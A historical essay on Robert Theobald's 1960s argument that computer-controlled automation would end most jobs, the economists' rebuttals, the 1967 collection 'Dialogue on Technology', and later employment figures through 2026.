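# Dialogue on Technology (1967): Robert Theobald's collection and the automation controversy

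## Theobald and the case against relying on jobs, to 1964

*Dialogue on Technology*, by McIrvine, Cozart and colleagues (1967), is a 109-page collection published by Bobbs-Merrill of Indianapolis. Its seven contributors include the economist Robert Theobald. The collection came out of an American dispute of the 1960s over whether computers, combined with automatic machines, would end the need for most human labour. Theobald thought they would, and by the summer of 1964 he had worked out his argument and found some eminent supporters.

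Theobald, the India-born son of a British businessman, studied economics at Cambridge and later at Harvard, according to The Seattle Times' *Robert Theobald, 70, Futurist And Author* (1999). He dropped out of graduate school at Harvard and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Robert Theobald*, preferred to be called a "radical economist" rather than a "futurist". He advised private firms and at first wrote about poor countries. Kornbluh (2004), in *If The Goods Have Ceased to be Urgent, Where is the Fraud?*, counts *The Challenge of Abundance* (1961) as Theobald's first book on conditions in the United States. *Free Men and Free Markets* followed in 1963. It began as a nine-chapter essay that filled the May 11 issue of The Nation that year, according to the magazine's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History*.

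Theobald argued in that essay that economists still treated their subject as the art of distributing scarce resources, although technology had made the premise of scarcity obsolete. The country's problem was now abundance, by which he meant the ability to produce almost unlimited goods and services. As evidence, he cited farm surpluses and more than $60 billion of additional output that existing plant could have produced but did not. A critic reported this evidence without enthusiasm in *New Radicalism* (1965). Theobald expected unemployment to rise anyway, especially among the unskilled, older workers, the young and minorities, and argued that "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would prevent it. He thought retraining and unemployment insurance would not help either. He proposed instead a guaranteed income, a constitutional right to enough money for a decent life whether or not one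 worked.

The year before, the free-market economist Milton Friedman had proposed another kind of guaranteed income as a simpler replacement for the welfare system. According to an essay in *The Point*, Theobald argued instead that firms habitually produced less than they could, so government should give people the purchasing power to buy the rest. He did not want to abolish the market, and wrote that government control of it would fail and restrict freedom. That passage led the critic in *New Radicalism* to class him as an economic conservative.

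Factories had stood idle in every slump because people lacked the money to buy their goods, so idle factories alone were not evidence that the jobs would not return. Theobald thought the nature of the new machines would keep employers from calling the workers back this time.

### Automation and cybernation

Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, used an engine block to explain the difference between automation and cybernation. Under automation, a series of machines turns a block of metal into a finished engine block without anyone touching it. Such a line is fast and accurate but inflexible, so Theobald thought automation could put only a limited number of people out of work. Cybernation adds a computer, which he described as "effectively a machine which will make decisions", to control the automated machinery. A few people at computers could then run whole interlocking systems,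 the newest of which could almost repair themselves. Machines had already surpassed human muscle in the industrial revolution, and with cybernation they would take over repetitive mental work too.

Donald Michael coined the word "cybernation" in *Cybernation* (Michael, 1962), a pamphlet for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California, to avoid repeating "automation" and "computers" in every sentence. He took it from "cybernetics", the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in people and machines. Michael used the word for automatic devices that sense and move things, computers that process information, and mixed systems such as an oil refinery under computer control. Theobald used it only for the combination, with the computer in charge of the machinery.

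Michael's best point was that employers who cybernate do not usually build a mechanical copy of each worker they displace. Electronics firms automated by switching to printed circuits, which needed no hand wiring, rather than by inventing a machine to imitate the motions of wiring by hand. Michael thought that if the building trades went the same way, architects would design houses without bricks to lay, and nobody would need a mechanical bricklayer. So a job is not necessarily safe just because a machine could not perform its motions.

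Michael gathered figures to show that cybernation was under way. Production jobs in the chemical industry had fallen by 3% since 1956 while output rose by 27%. The steel industry could run at full capacity with 17,000 fewer people than in 1955, even though that capacity had grown by a fifth. He doubted the common expectation that service industries would take in displaced factory workers, because services were cybernating too. The Census Bureau needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 but only 50 in 1960, and the Bell telephone system carried 50% more calls than ten years earlier with only 10% more staff. He expected middle managers to be displaced also, and he thought that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as well as most middle-level people.

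All these figures describe single industries, firms or tasks. They show that employment in steel or census work could fall without a matching fall in output, but not whether the people who left found jobs elsewhere, and the argument about the whole economy depends on that. The Census Bureau case is not cybernation in Theobald's narrower sense, because the computer was not connected to automated machinery. Readers were still alarmed. The reviewer in Dissent's *Cybernation* wondered whether industrial workers would soon have any hours of work at all, then conceded that this might be too extreme and asked how many millions would lose their jobs.

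### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 W. H. Ferry, a vice-president of the Center that had published Michael's pamphlet, sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* on behalf of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964). More than thirty people signed it, including Theobald, the chemist Linus Pauling, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (who agreed broadly, "though not entirely so"), the Detroit car worker and writer James Boggs, and Michael Harrington, whose book *The Other America* had drawn attention to poverty. Another signer, the economist Robert Heilbroner, had called the guaranteed income "a cute idea" the year before, as Theobald (1966) reminded him in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*.

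The three revolutions of the title were cybernation, nuclear weapons that could destroy civilisation but could not win a war, and the worldwide demand for human rights. The committee gave most of its space to cybernation, which it tied to civil rights. Black Americans had marched on Washington in 1963 for jobs as well as freedom. But the committee wrote that cybernation was hitting them hardest, and that the tradition of work and income they were trying to enter was vanishing even for white workers. It called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax".

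The economic argument starts from an assumption behind national policy since the Employment Act of 1946, that anyone who wanted a job could find one and live decently on the pay. The committee used the term "income-through-jobs link" for this arrangement, in which most people get their right to consume from a paid job. If a firm cybernates and makes more with fewer workers, those it dismisses fall back on unemployment insurance, social security or relief. These pay for little beyond necessities, so the dismissed workers become what the committee called "minimum consumers". The firms whose goods they would have bought then make less and need fewer workers, whose own spending falls in turn. Eventually machines sit idle while people need what those machines could produce.

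If the country could already make enough for everyone, producing more would not help the poor, who lacked a claim on the output. The committee therefore concluded that the major economic problem was now how to distribute abundance, and that the income-through-jobs link had become "the main brake" on what a cybernated economy could produce.

Most economists held that meeting the need for schools, parks, houses and clean water at home, and the needs of billions of poor people abroad, would employ everybody. The signers knew this argument and accepted that the needs existed, but denied that the industrial system had any adequate mechanism for turning them into spending. They added that existing demand depended heavily on the military and space budgets, which absorbed 10% of national output, directly employed 6 to 8 million people and supported at least as many jobs indirectly. Johnson and his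 defence secretary had already begun to cut this spending.

This argument combines two separate claims. Any fall in spending will set off the chain of lost wages and lost sales, whether or not computers caused it. A government can halt the chain by cutting taxes or buying more itself, which raises aggregate demand, the total spending on goods and services. Cybernation makes a difference only if employers meet the extra demand with more machines and hire hardly anyone. The committee also believed they would, since it attributed excessive unemployment to machines whose capability was rising faster than many people could keep up with. Its case for giving up on full employment depends on that belief, not on the chain of lost sales.

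### The figures

The committee's evidence for a break with the past was the growth of output per man-hour, which averaged more than 3.5% a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963. It described this as well above both the historical and the post-war rate. *Automation and the State*, an article in Commentary, puts the growth at 2% a year from 1909 to 1947, about 3% from 1947 to 1960, and 3.6% from 1960 to 1963. More than half of the acceleration therefore came before 1960, the year from which the committee dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation. The remaining rise, about 0.6 percentage points over three years, is weak evidence of a revolution. Even ordinary productivity growth, though, meant that the economy needed many new jobs. Commentary calculated that, with 60 million people in the private labour force, the economy had to create 2.1 million jobs a year to offset rising productivity, and another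 1.5 million for young people starting work.

The committee believed unemployment was even worse than the official figures showed. The official rate had stayed at or above 5.5% during the 1960s, and was around 15% for teenagers and 30% for Black teenagers. Black workers were regularly more than twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed. These figures left out people who had given up looking for work, and counted as employed the nearly 4% of the labour force who in 1962 wanted full-time work but could find only part-time. The committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, compared with the official 4 million. It called this estimate reasonable but did not show the calculation.

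The argument relied heavily on discouraged workers. The committee said unemployment had levelled off at 5.5% because defeated people had left the labour force. Theobald gave the same explanation in August, when the rate had fallen to 5.1%. On this reading, a rise in unemployment supports the thesis, but a fall doesn't count against it. The share of the population working or looking for work would be a fairer test. The committee said this share was declining but gave no figure.

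Its most startling figure was that private industry had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts", a phrase the committee did not define. Well over half of the new jobs were in the public sector, mostly in teaching. Well over a million others may fall into neither group. The committee presumably attributed these to government orders, but a reader cannot check where it drew the line. It concluded from these figures that private job creation had almost entirely ceased outside services, and that once cybernation reached the services, no significant job creation would remain in the private sector.

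The committee also found that a permanent class of poor people was forming. Some 38 million Americans, almost a fifth of the population, lived in poverty, and the poorest fifth received 4.7% of total income in 1963, compared with 4.9% in 1944. This nearly unchanged share suggests that nineteen years of growth had done little for the relative position of the poor, whatever role automation played.

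### Income as a right, and the transition

The committee's central proposal was a guaranteed income. It wanted an "unqualified commitment" from society that everyone would have enough money to live on, and it regarded such an income as a right. This income would replace the patchwork of unemployment insurance, welfare and relief. The committee did not name a sum or estimate the cost.

The change would take time, and the later pages of the memorandum contain a programme for the interval. Much of it would have been familiar to any New Dealer:

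- training for an additional 100,000 teachers a year;
- at least $2 billion a year for public works such as dams, ports and pollution control;
- 700,000 to 1,000,000 units of low-cost housing a year;
- rapid transit, and public power from coal in distressed areas;
- a tax reform to redistribute income, with wider use of an excess profits tax.

Trade unions would organise the unemployed and bargain for them. Government would use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation, and democratically controlled planning bodies would study its effects at different rates of innovation. The committee estimated that each $1 billion would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so the minimum public works budget would have employed 300,000 to 400,000 people, a small fraction of the 8 million it thought wanted work. The signers wrote that it would be "deceptive" to present such measures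 as likely to produce full employment.

Theobald would not endorse even that much. A footnote records that he and Boggs disagreed with the other signers about the transition. They held that machines would fill any new conventional jobs, and that people would move into new forms of "work" and "leisure". They therefore thought the programme of dams and houses suited the problems of a scarcity economy and would do little to bring about the economy of abundance. Their position was the more consistent one, because it makes little sense to spend billions creating jobs if machines are going to fill them.

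On April 6, 1964, Lee C. White, an assistant special counsel to the President, thanked Ferry, pointed to the war on poverty and to a proposed commission on technological change, and promised the memorandum "thoughtful consideration".

### Theobald's own programme

Theobald published *Cybernation and Human Rights* in the magazine *Liberation* that August. Several of its paragraphs on unemployment match the memorandum almost word for word, so either he drafted much of that part of the memorandum or he reused it afterwards. The article's proposals are bolder than the memorandum's, and its tone is more cheerful. Theobald described the shortage of work that others feared as "the lifting of the curse of Adam".

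Modern readers are most likely to remember the article for its forecast that conventional work might need only 10% or even 2% of the labour force. Theobald credited the estimate to "some authorities", whom he did not name, and he set no date for it. His own forecast was less extreme but still sweeping. He predicted that machines would take over all repetitive physical and mental production tasks "in the relatively near future", and said that a large proportion of the people born in the fifties and sixties had no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job.

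Theobald's estimates of abundance fell far short of the "effectively unlimited quantities" of goods and services that he promised elsewhere in the article. He calculated that the economy could already add at least $30 billion of goods and services to its output each year, and that the annual addition would reach $40 billion before the end of the sixties, at least $60 billion well before the end of the seventies, and $150 billion by the end of the century. He called these estimates conservative. An annual addition that increases fivefold in 36 years grows at about 4.6% a year. That is healthy growth, and a country that enjoyed it could certainly afford to abolish poverty.

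Theobald's first priority was a guaranteed income. Every individual would have an absolute constitutional right to an income adequate to live with dignity, and no government agency, court or other body could suspend or limit the payments. He argued that many existing jobs were already make-work and that the need for workers would keep falling, so it was "nonsensical" to make the right to an income depend on finding a job. The payments would also protect dissenters, he thought, because they would risk less by speaking out if nobody could cut off their income. He regarded the guaranteed income as the precondition for dealing with the real problems of the coming decades, most of which people had hardly begun to discuss.

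Education was the first of these. Theobald held that a student's work is at least as relevant as a factory worker's, and that students should draw a salary for it, starting perhaps at age 14 and rising as they got older. The salary would show young people that society valued them, and by accepting it they would recognise an obligation in return. He also thought everyone should receive medical care, regardless of income.

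He then added three rights of a different sort. Sellers would be responsible for the quality of their goods and would refund some multiple of the price when a product didn't meet the claims made for it. Anyone who sold to the public would have to sell to everyone. He wanted this rule in the Constitution as a complete answer to racial discrimination in trade. People would also have a right to information free of deliberate distortion for private gain, and those who distorted it, including advertisers and academics, would face sanctions. He did not explain how a government might punish distortion while protecting the dissent he prized.

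He looked to the civil rights and labour movements to win all this, and he quoted Martin Luther King's call for a "Bill of Rights for the Disadvantaged" that would cover poor whites as well. He accepted that the civil rights movement would lose the supporters who wanted justice for Black Americans alone if it took up the wider programme. He treated the economists more briefly, writing that many people had attacked the guaranteed income and that their arguments had failed to convince him, but he did not say what those arguments were.

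## The dispute over market adjustment, 1964 to 1966

Most leading economists thought unemployment was high because consumers, firms and government were spending too little. The sociologist Daniel Bell put their case to general readers in *The Bogey of Automation*, published in The New York Review of Books in August 1965, and cited Paul Samuelson, Robert Solow and James Tobin as holding this view. On this view, a government could restore jobs by cutting taxes or spending more, and did not need to invent a new system of income.

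The argument relied on market adjustment, the process by which lower prices, new demand and new industries re-employ workers whom machines displace. It works only if spending keeps up. A car plant that doubles its output per worker keeps all its staff only if it sells twice as many cars, and the people it dismisses find other work only if customers elsewhere buy more. Bell blamed the Eisenhower administration for letting spending lag. Output had grown by 3.8% a year from 1947 to 1957 but by only 3.1% from 1957 to 1962, while the labour force grew by 800,000 people a year.

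Bell thought automation did little harm where demand was growing. His best example was the federal government, which had bought computers as eagerly as anyone. A survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten agencies found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, of whom no more than 2%, about 33 people, had lost their jobs. The survey did not count the clerks the agencies would have hired without computers, and Bell conceded that an automating industry creates fewer additional jobs.

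### How much growth was needed

Output has to grow merely to keep the unemployment rate where it is. An hour of work yields more each year, so a country that produces no more than it did last year needs fewer hours of work, and meanwhile more people want jobs. Shorter working hours offset part of this by spreading the work more widely. As a rough rule:

required growth = productivity growth + labour-force growth − yearly fall in hours per worker

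This calculation is a reconstruction from figures of the period. Johnson's *Annual Message to the Congress* (1964) put output at an annual rate of $600 billion in the last quarter of 1963. The other figures come from *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress had set up in August 1964. Productivity in the whole economy was rising by 2.8% a year. The labour force had grown by 1.5% a year between 1953 and 1960, and annual hours were falling by 0.3% to 0.4%. Using the lower figure for hours, output had to grow by 2.8 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 4.0%, or $24 billion a year.

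*The Triple Revolution* put the required growth at $30 billion, which is 5% of $600 billion. The committee did not explain how it reached this figure, but its own productivity figure of 3.5%, added to labour-force growth of 1.5% with no allowance for shorter hours, gives exactly 5%. Its estimate was therefore high but not unreasonable. The two sides were about $6 billion apart on the growth required. They disagreed much more about whether demand could grow that fast and whether employers would respond by hiring.

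Demand did grow that fast. Johnson (1965) reported in *Statement by the President Reviewing the Economic Gains of 1964* that output was more than $35 billion higher than a year earlier, though part of that increase came from higher prices. The National Commission put average growth from 1960 to 1965 at 4.6% a year after adjusting for inflation. Unemployment fell from 5.5% in January 1964, shortly before a large tax cut took effect, to 5.1% that August, 4.1% at the end of 1965, and 4.0% when the Commission finished its report in February 1966.

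The committee attributed the earlier levelling-off to discouraged workers who had stopped looking for jobs. That cannot explain this fall, because employment rose by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965.

The war in Vietnam complicates the economists' success, because military demand had combined with the tax cut to bring unemployment down, as the Commission acknowledged. Donald Michael, who wrote *Cybernation*, answered Bell in a letter to the *New York Review* in November 1965, doubting that the American kind of economy could reach full employment without a war. Bell replied that West Germany, France, Japan and the Scandinavian countries had had full employment, and even labour shortages, for ten years in peacetime. For the dispute with Theobald, though, it hardly matters whether the additional spending came from the army or from taxpayers. His case depended on employers meeting new demand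 without hiring, and in 1965 they hired in large numbers.

Bell also questioned how much more the economy could produce. He estimated that running every plant at full capacity would raise output by no more than 7% or 8%. On output of roughly $635 billion at the start of 1965, that is $44 billion to $51 billion. Theobald's 1963 estimate of more than $60 billion, made when more factories stood idle, was not very different. Theobald took a gap of this size as proof that scarcity was over, but Bell noted that the country's modest goals for health, schools and cities would cost far more.

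### Silberman and Seligman

Charles Silberman, a writer at the business magazine *Fortune*, denied that there was much automation to worry about. His January 1965 article, *The Real News About Automation*, opened by calling automation's effect on employment "wildly and irresponsibly exaggerated, principally by social scientists", a phrase the writer Jack Ludwig (1966) quoted with distaste. Silberman pointed out that ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process, and none was about to get one. He later expanded the attack into a book, whose targets included Michael and the whole Triple Revolution committee, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Myths of Automation*.

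Bell quoted Silberman's finding and added a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which accounted for almost half of civilian employment. According to the study, only 14 of them could possibly use computers to control production in the coming decade, and eight of those, including oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised. Michael objected that nobody could predict so exactly how fast an industry would cybernate.

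Full automation was also a very strict standard. Michael wrote that no serious student expected it soon, and that unemployment would become desperate long before most industries came near it. Ludwig thought one side was describing the dislocation that full automation could bring, while the other was describing the small dislocation that limited automation had brought so far. This is fair to Theobald's long-range forecasts, which Silberman's evidence could not refute. But the committee had also said that cybernation was already causing excessive unemployment in 1964, and the scarcity of cybernated factories is strong evidence against that claim.

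Ben Seligman, an economist who had signed the memorandum, answered Silberman in *Dissent*'s *Notebook*. He noted that *Look* and *The New York Times* had run similar articles within days of *Fortune*'s, and he argued that the "counterattack" distorted facts and relied on an archaic idea of the economic forces involved. He had already set out his own view of those forces in the 1964 *Commentary* article on automation and the state.

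Seligman accepted that a tax cut would raise demand, but thought the new spending would miss the people who most needed it. Mature industries such as cars, steel, clothing and food-processing were shedding workers because their sales grew slowly and automation let them meet that growth with fewer people. A laid-off miner or meat-packer could not step into the kinds of work that were expanding, many of which were in government. When Studebaker closed its car plant in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963, it gave one week's notice to 7,000 workers, more than 7% of the city's labour force. Seligman wrote that national output had sometimes grown by 6% a year without producing new jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled.

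Retraining programs were too small to help much. Federal courses trained 27,500 unemployed people in 1963, and only 17,000 of them used what they had learned. Seligman still wanted better training, along with public works for several million unskilled people and help with moving for work, as in Sweden. At least a million people, apart from the elderly, would probably never work again, and he proposed simply giving them enough money to live decently.

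Seligman also explained that the memorandum's figure of 200,000 private jobs covered only full-time jobs created by private demand, about 5% of the increase in jobs. Private demand had also created some 600,000 part-time jobs, another 14% of the increase, so the memorandum had left out most of the jobs it created.

*The Statues of Daedalus* (Harrington, 1965) added that the tax cut included a bonus for corporations, which could spend it on cybernation. This was a reasonable worry, since a policy meant to create jobs might have helped fund machines that eliminated them.

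The results contradicted Seligman's expectations for unskilled workers. According to the National Commission, unemployment in 1965 fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less and from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had stopped at high school. It hardly changed for college graduates. Even in Detroit, where Seligman had expected car sales to grow too slowly, Bell reported that jobs were increasing and that unemployment was below the national average.

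Seligman was more accurate about factory work. Howard Bowen, the Commission's chairman, counted 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War, despite two years of recovery. Many displaced workers therefore had to find a different kind of job, often in a different place. Michael complained that national averages conceal this sort of damage, repeating the Secretary of Labor's joke that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer is comfortable on average.

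### The National Commission's findings

The National Commission's fourteen members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, Thomas Watson of IBM, and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. Bell and Solow were also members, so the commission's report is not fully independent of the case Bell had made in the *New York Review*, which relied on Solow's research. But the commission had a larger staff and many commissioned studies to draw on.

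It put growth in private output per man-hour at 2% a year before the end of the Second World War, and at 3.2% from 1947 to 1965. The change was substantial, since output per hour doubles in 36 years at 2% a year and in about 24 at 3%. But much of the increase came from farming. Without agriculture, the rate rose only from 2% to 2.5%. Bell attributed the farm gains to surplus workers leaving for better-paid jobs in town, which raised the output of those who stayed, with or without automation.

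The Commission also had Frank Lynn study 20 major innovations for signs of acceleration. He found that before the First World War, it typically took 30 years for the commercial value of a technical discovery to be recognized, while after the Second World War it took 9. Bringing a product to market then took another five years, down from seven. The Commission acknowledged that 20 cases were too few to settle much. It concluded that the pace of change had increased, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely in the next decade. Congress had asked it to look only ten years ahead, so it did not assess what machines might do by the end of the century.

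The Commission's report blamed the high unemployment after 1953 on "passive public policy". It argued that unemployment would not have risen if growth had been 0.4 percentage points higher each year between 1953 and 1960. The Commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", meaning that technology helped to determine which workers lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

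It pictured the labour market as a queue, with the most sought-after workers at the front. When demand is weak, employers hire from the front and turn the rest away, often using a diploma as a rough filter. When demand rises, they reach further back. This explains why the least educated can have the highest unemployment even when they are able to do the jobs, and why their position improved most in 1965. Training moves a person up the queue, but if there are no more jobs, somebody else moves down.

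The Commission expected the next decade to be difficult. The labour force was about to grow by 1.9% a year, so output would have to grow by more than 4% a year just to hold unemployment steady, and the economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% a year for long. The Commission wanted the government to reduce unemployment to 3.5% or less by the beginning of 1967.

It proposed public jobs for people at the back of the hiring queue, in hospitals, schools, parks and similar services, starting with about 500,000 full-time posts at a cost of $2 billion. It estimated that such services could eventually employ 5.3 million people with relatively low skills.

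It also proposed that Congress study an income floor. The existing welfare system reached fewer than a quarter of the 35 million poor and cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar a family earned. Under a negative income tax, the Treasury would pay families below a set income and reduce the payment by only part of any increase in earnings, so families would still gain by working. Cost estimates ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the level of the floor. Closing half the gap between the incomes of the poor and the poverty line would cost $5 billion to $8 billion.

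The Commission rejected Theobald's diagnosis, but its proposed income floor went a long way towards his own proposal. It thought nearly everyone should earn a living, and wanted the floor for those who "cannot or should not participate in the job economy", arguing that a rich country could afford to look after them. Theobald's proposed right to an income was not limited to this group.

### Income without work

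Robert Cunningham, a philosopher at the University of San Francisco, objected to the principle. He argued in Modern Age that the committee wanted to keep the praise attached to the word "work" while dropping the condition that somebody else wants the product enough to pay for it. He was also uneasy about an "unqualified right to an income" because he thought rights belong to justice, and this was a right to charity.

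He also did not believe in abundance. If the average family's income rose from $7,000 to $50,000 a year, he argued, people would still want more than they had and would still have to choose, so economics would not be obsolete. Even if fifty million robots marched out of the ground to work for nothing, he saw no reason for permanent unemployment, though goods would become much cheaper and a great many people would have to change jobs. Real machines also cost money, and he quoted an estimate by the economist Yale Brozen that automating American manufacturing as fully as possible would cost $2.5 trillion, at a time when manufacturers were investing about $15 billion a year.

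Brozen's figure was a good answer to anyone who expected workerless factories within a few years, but only if automation stayed expensive. The robot story is less convincing because Cunningham assumed that people would keep wanting things the robots could not fully supply, an assumption Theobald disputed. Even so, Cunningham saw merit in a negative income tax for people who were both poor and unemployable, to replace the existing tangle of welfare programmes.

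In December 1966, a reviewer of the Commission's report in The New York Review of Books raised a harder objection to the economists. Spending was by then high enough to push up prices, and the reviewer accepted that governments could manage demand, at least roughly. But he pointed out that the United States had twenty million working horses in 1910, and that their number had risen for as long as anyone had counted. A commission on horse employment in 1907, he argued, would have extended the trend and recommended enough demand to keep them all working. No amount of deficit spending could have saved the horses' jobs once cars, trucks and tractors arrived.

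Bell gave a partial answer in his reply to Michael, using an argument from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. In this argument, people move to the tasks where the machine's advantage is smallest, and total employment depends on demand.

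Simon's argument shows that people will have work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. After the tractor arrived, a horse could still pull a plough, but its work was often worth less than its feed. The reviewer concluded that the real issue was how to divide national income between people who live by their labour and people who own machines and land. He thought a minimum income could by itself offset any loss to labour. On this reasoning, Theobald's proposal might be right even if his forecast of mass unemployment was wrong.

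### Ellul and Theobald

Theobald and his economist critics agreed that governments could decide what to do with the new machines. Jacques Ellul, a French historian and sociologist at the University of Bordeaux, doubted that they could. His book *The Technological Society* was about "technique", his word for efficient methods of every kind, in administration as much as in factories. Theobald reviewed it in *The Nation* in October 1964 and blamed the current pattern of technical progress on rivalry between nations and on the race between production and demand. The magazine printed Ellul's response and Theobald's reply together on May 24, 1965.

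Ellul (1965), in *The Biology of Technique*, argued that technique had become the environment in which people live, and that like the natural environment it obeys its own laws. He quoted the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who thought that techniques evolve much as living species do and tend to escape human control. Ellul concluded that economic reform or better relations between countries would change practically nothing. They might remove what he called secondary characteristics, among which he counted the concentration camp, but the underlying process would continue. He also asked who could take control. Politicians and technicians were too involved, philosophers and artists had no technical standing, and one person's decisions could not alter the course of a society. He thought only a psychological and spiritual revolution in a large group of people would be enough, and he saw no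 sign of one.

Theobald replied that societies could not control technique because each had to balance supply and demand, earn enough from exports to pay for its imports, and try to deter attack. As long as these constraints lasted, a society could hardly even see where technique was taking it. He argued that several kinds of economy were compatible with the new technology, and that people would determine, by choice or by default, which of them developed.

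Each man conceded a good deal. Theobald agreed that technique had largely become independent of economics, and that it would guide the future until people understood the problem. Ellul granted that technique had left people better fed. He wrote that he was describing a growing probability, not an inevitable doom, and that people who woke up to the danger had the resources to find "the path to a new freedom". Theobald noticed that this was hard to reconcile with the idea of a technique that obeys only its own laws.

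Theobald did not answer Ellul's main objection, that economic reform would not bring technique under control. He replied that control was impossible without reform, which can be true even if Ellul was right. To refute Ellul, he needed an example of a country that had changed its economic system and then directed its technology differently, and he gave none. His programme would also have left two of the three constraints in place, since a guaranteed income does not pay for imports or deter an attack. The weakness in Ellul's position is that he could dismiss almost any difference between societies as secondary, so it is hard to say what evidence would have changed his mind.

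Theobald expected a small minority to act. He wrote that societies had always changed through the wisdom and courage of a few people, and that modern communications gave those few more power than ever, if they learned to use them. He believed that a movement to challenge the foundations of the economic system had begun in the United States in the previous two or three years, with members from every discipline and interest group. Its basic problem, in his view, was to bring these scattered people together to analyse the situation and act on it.

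## The 1967 volume: contributors, format and argument

In 1967 Bobbs-Merrill published several short books, each bringing together a group of writers on a single subject, much as Theobald had wanted. The publisher called them dialogues, a word The Nation had already used to head his exchange with Ellul. *Dialogue on Technology* was number 2 in the series.

The seven contributors were Theobald, Edward McIrvine, William R. Cozart, Richard Kean, C. R. DeCarlo, Myron B. Bloy and Jacob Landau. The book's 109 pages averaged fewer than 16 per contributor, enough for a short essay with footnotes but not for the kind of evidence that the National Commission had gathered the year before.

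### Theobald's role

McIrvine probably edited the book, although the trade listing on Books.org credits it to Theobald alone. The philosophy database PhilArchive names McIrvine as editor in its entry for one of the essays, and a library catalogue lists the book under McIrvine's name, with Theobald last among six joint authors. The trade listing is weaker evidence because it gives the publisher as Macmillan, while the library records give Bobbs-Merrill. Somebody must also have compiled or revised the listing later, since it includes an ISBN, a book number that became an international standard only in 1970.

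Theobald may instead have been general editor of the series. He wrote the introduction to a companion volume, *Dialogue on Education*, by Kean, Theobald and colleagues (1967), but the catalogue lists Kean first, and Kean wrote an essay and the postscript. Books.org also credits Theobald with *Dialogues on Women* (1967), whose ISBN is only two title numbers away from the technology volume's. If Theobald supervised the series while others edited most of the books, a bookseller could easily have listed him as the author of each. However, none of these records lists him as general editor.

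### The series and the dialogue-focuser

The first book in the series was *Dialogue on Poverty* (1967), which one library lists under "The Campus dialogue series". "Campus" suggests that Bobbs-Merrill had student readers in mind. The education volume includes an essay by P. Werdell called "A student's aims in education", so students may also have written for the series. Poverty, technology and education had all been part of Theobald's programme in 1964.

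*Dialogue on Education* gives the clearest evidence of how the series was meant to work. An unsigned piece called "Dialogue-focuser: education" follows Theobald's introduction and precedes the signed essays. Its name and position suggest that it was meant to introduce the subject for group discussion. E. Schwartz contributed an essay to the same book on "the dialogue-focuser: a new model", so the contributors were also discussing the device itself. Kean called education through dialogue "a revolutionary imperative" in the title of his essay.

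Kean and Theobald are the only people who contributed to both the education and the technology volumes. They could have used the dialogue-focuser again in *Dialogue on Technology*, but its catalogue records do not list the contents, so this is uncertain.

### What the book discussed

One essay in the collection was *Educational Technology and Value Systems* (1967). DeCarlo probably wrote it, since PhilArchive's code for the entry begins with "DEC" and no other contributor's surname does. The title shows that at least part of the book dealt with education and values, which the economists arguing over tax cuts and hiring had mostly left aside. *The Triple Revolution* had discussed education too, but largely as a source of teaching jobs and worker training.

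One title is not enough to tell whether the whole book moved in that direction. The other essay titles, the contributors' occupations in 1967, and their arguments about cybernation, abundance or market adjustment have not been established. It is therefore unclear whether the book answered the economists, added anything to the economic case of 1964, or included contributors who disagreed with Theobald. Philosophers seem to have paid little attention to the essay on educational technology. PhilArchive lists no citations of it, although the database can easily miss citations in books and magazines of the 1960s.

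Theobald had edited another collection, *The Guaranteed Income*, in 1966, with the subtitle "Next Step in Socioeconomic Evolution?" That book was about one proposal, while the title of *Dialogue on Technology* names only a subject. The international library database VIAF lists Japanese and Spanish translations of the earlier collection from 1968 and an Italian one from 1972. The Spanish title, *Sueldo asegurado*, means roughly "assured salary", which is awkward because people would receive the income whether or not they had a job.

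Theobald's original argument about machines and jobs also stayed in circulation. In 1968 the New York publisher William Morrow published a book that included his essay *Cybernation and Human Rights*, which had the same title as his 1964 article. The book also discussed automation as a possible "tyrant" or "servant". Theobald began the essay by explaining that he did not use the word "cybernation" merely to sound new.

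## The forecasts against events, 1967 to 2026

American unemployment was low when *Dialogue on Technology* came out, averaging 3.8% in 1967 and 3.5% in 1969, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Theobald had written in 1964 that a large proportion of the people born in the fifties and sixties had no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job. In 2000, when those people were roughly 30 to 50 years old, 64.4% of the population aged 16 and over was employed, a larger share than in any other year since at least 1952.

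The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the number of people in work in October 2026 at 163.6 million, 2.2 times as many as in 1967. The adult population grew slightly less over the same period. About 96% of the labour force had a job, whereas Theobald had thought conventional work might one day need only 10%, or even 2%.

| | Unemployed, % of labour force | In work, % of population | Working or looking for work, % of population |
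|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 5.2 | 55.7 | 58.7 |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 57.3 | 59.6 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 56.1 | 61.2 |
| 1982 | 9.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| 2000 | 4.0 | 64.4 | 67.1 |
| 2010 | 9.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| 2019 | 3.7 | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| October 2026 | 4.1 | 59.3 | 61.9 |

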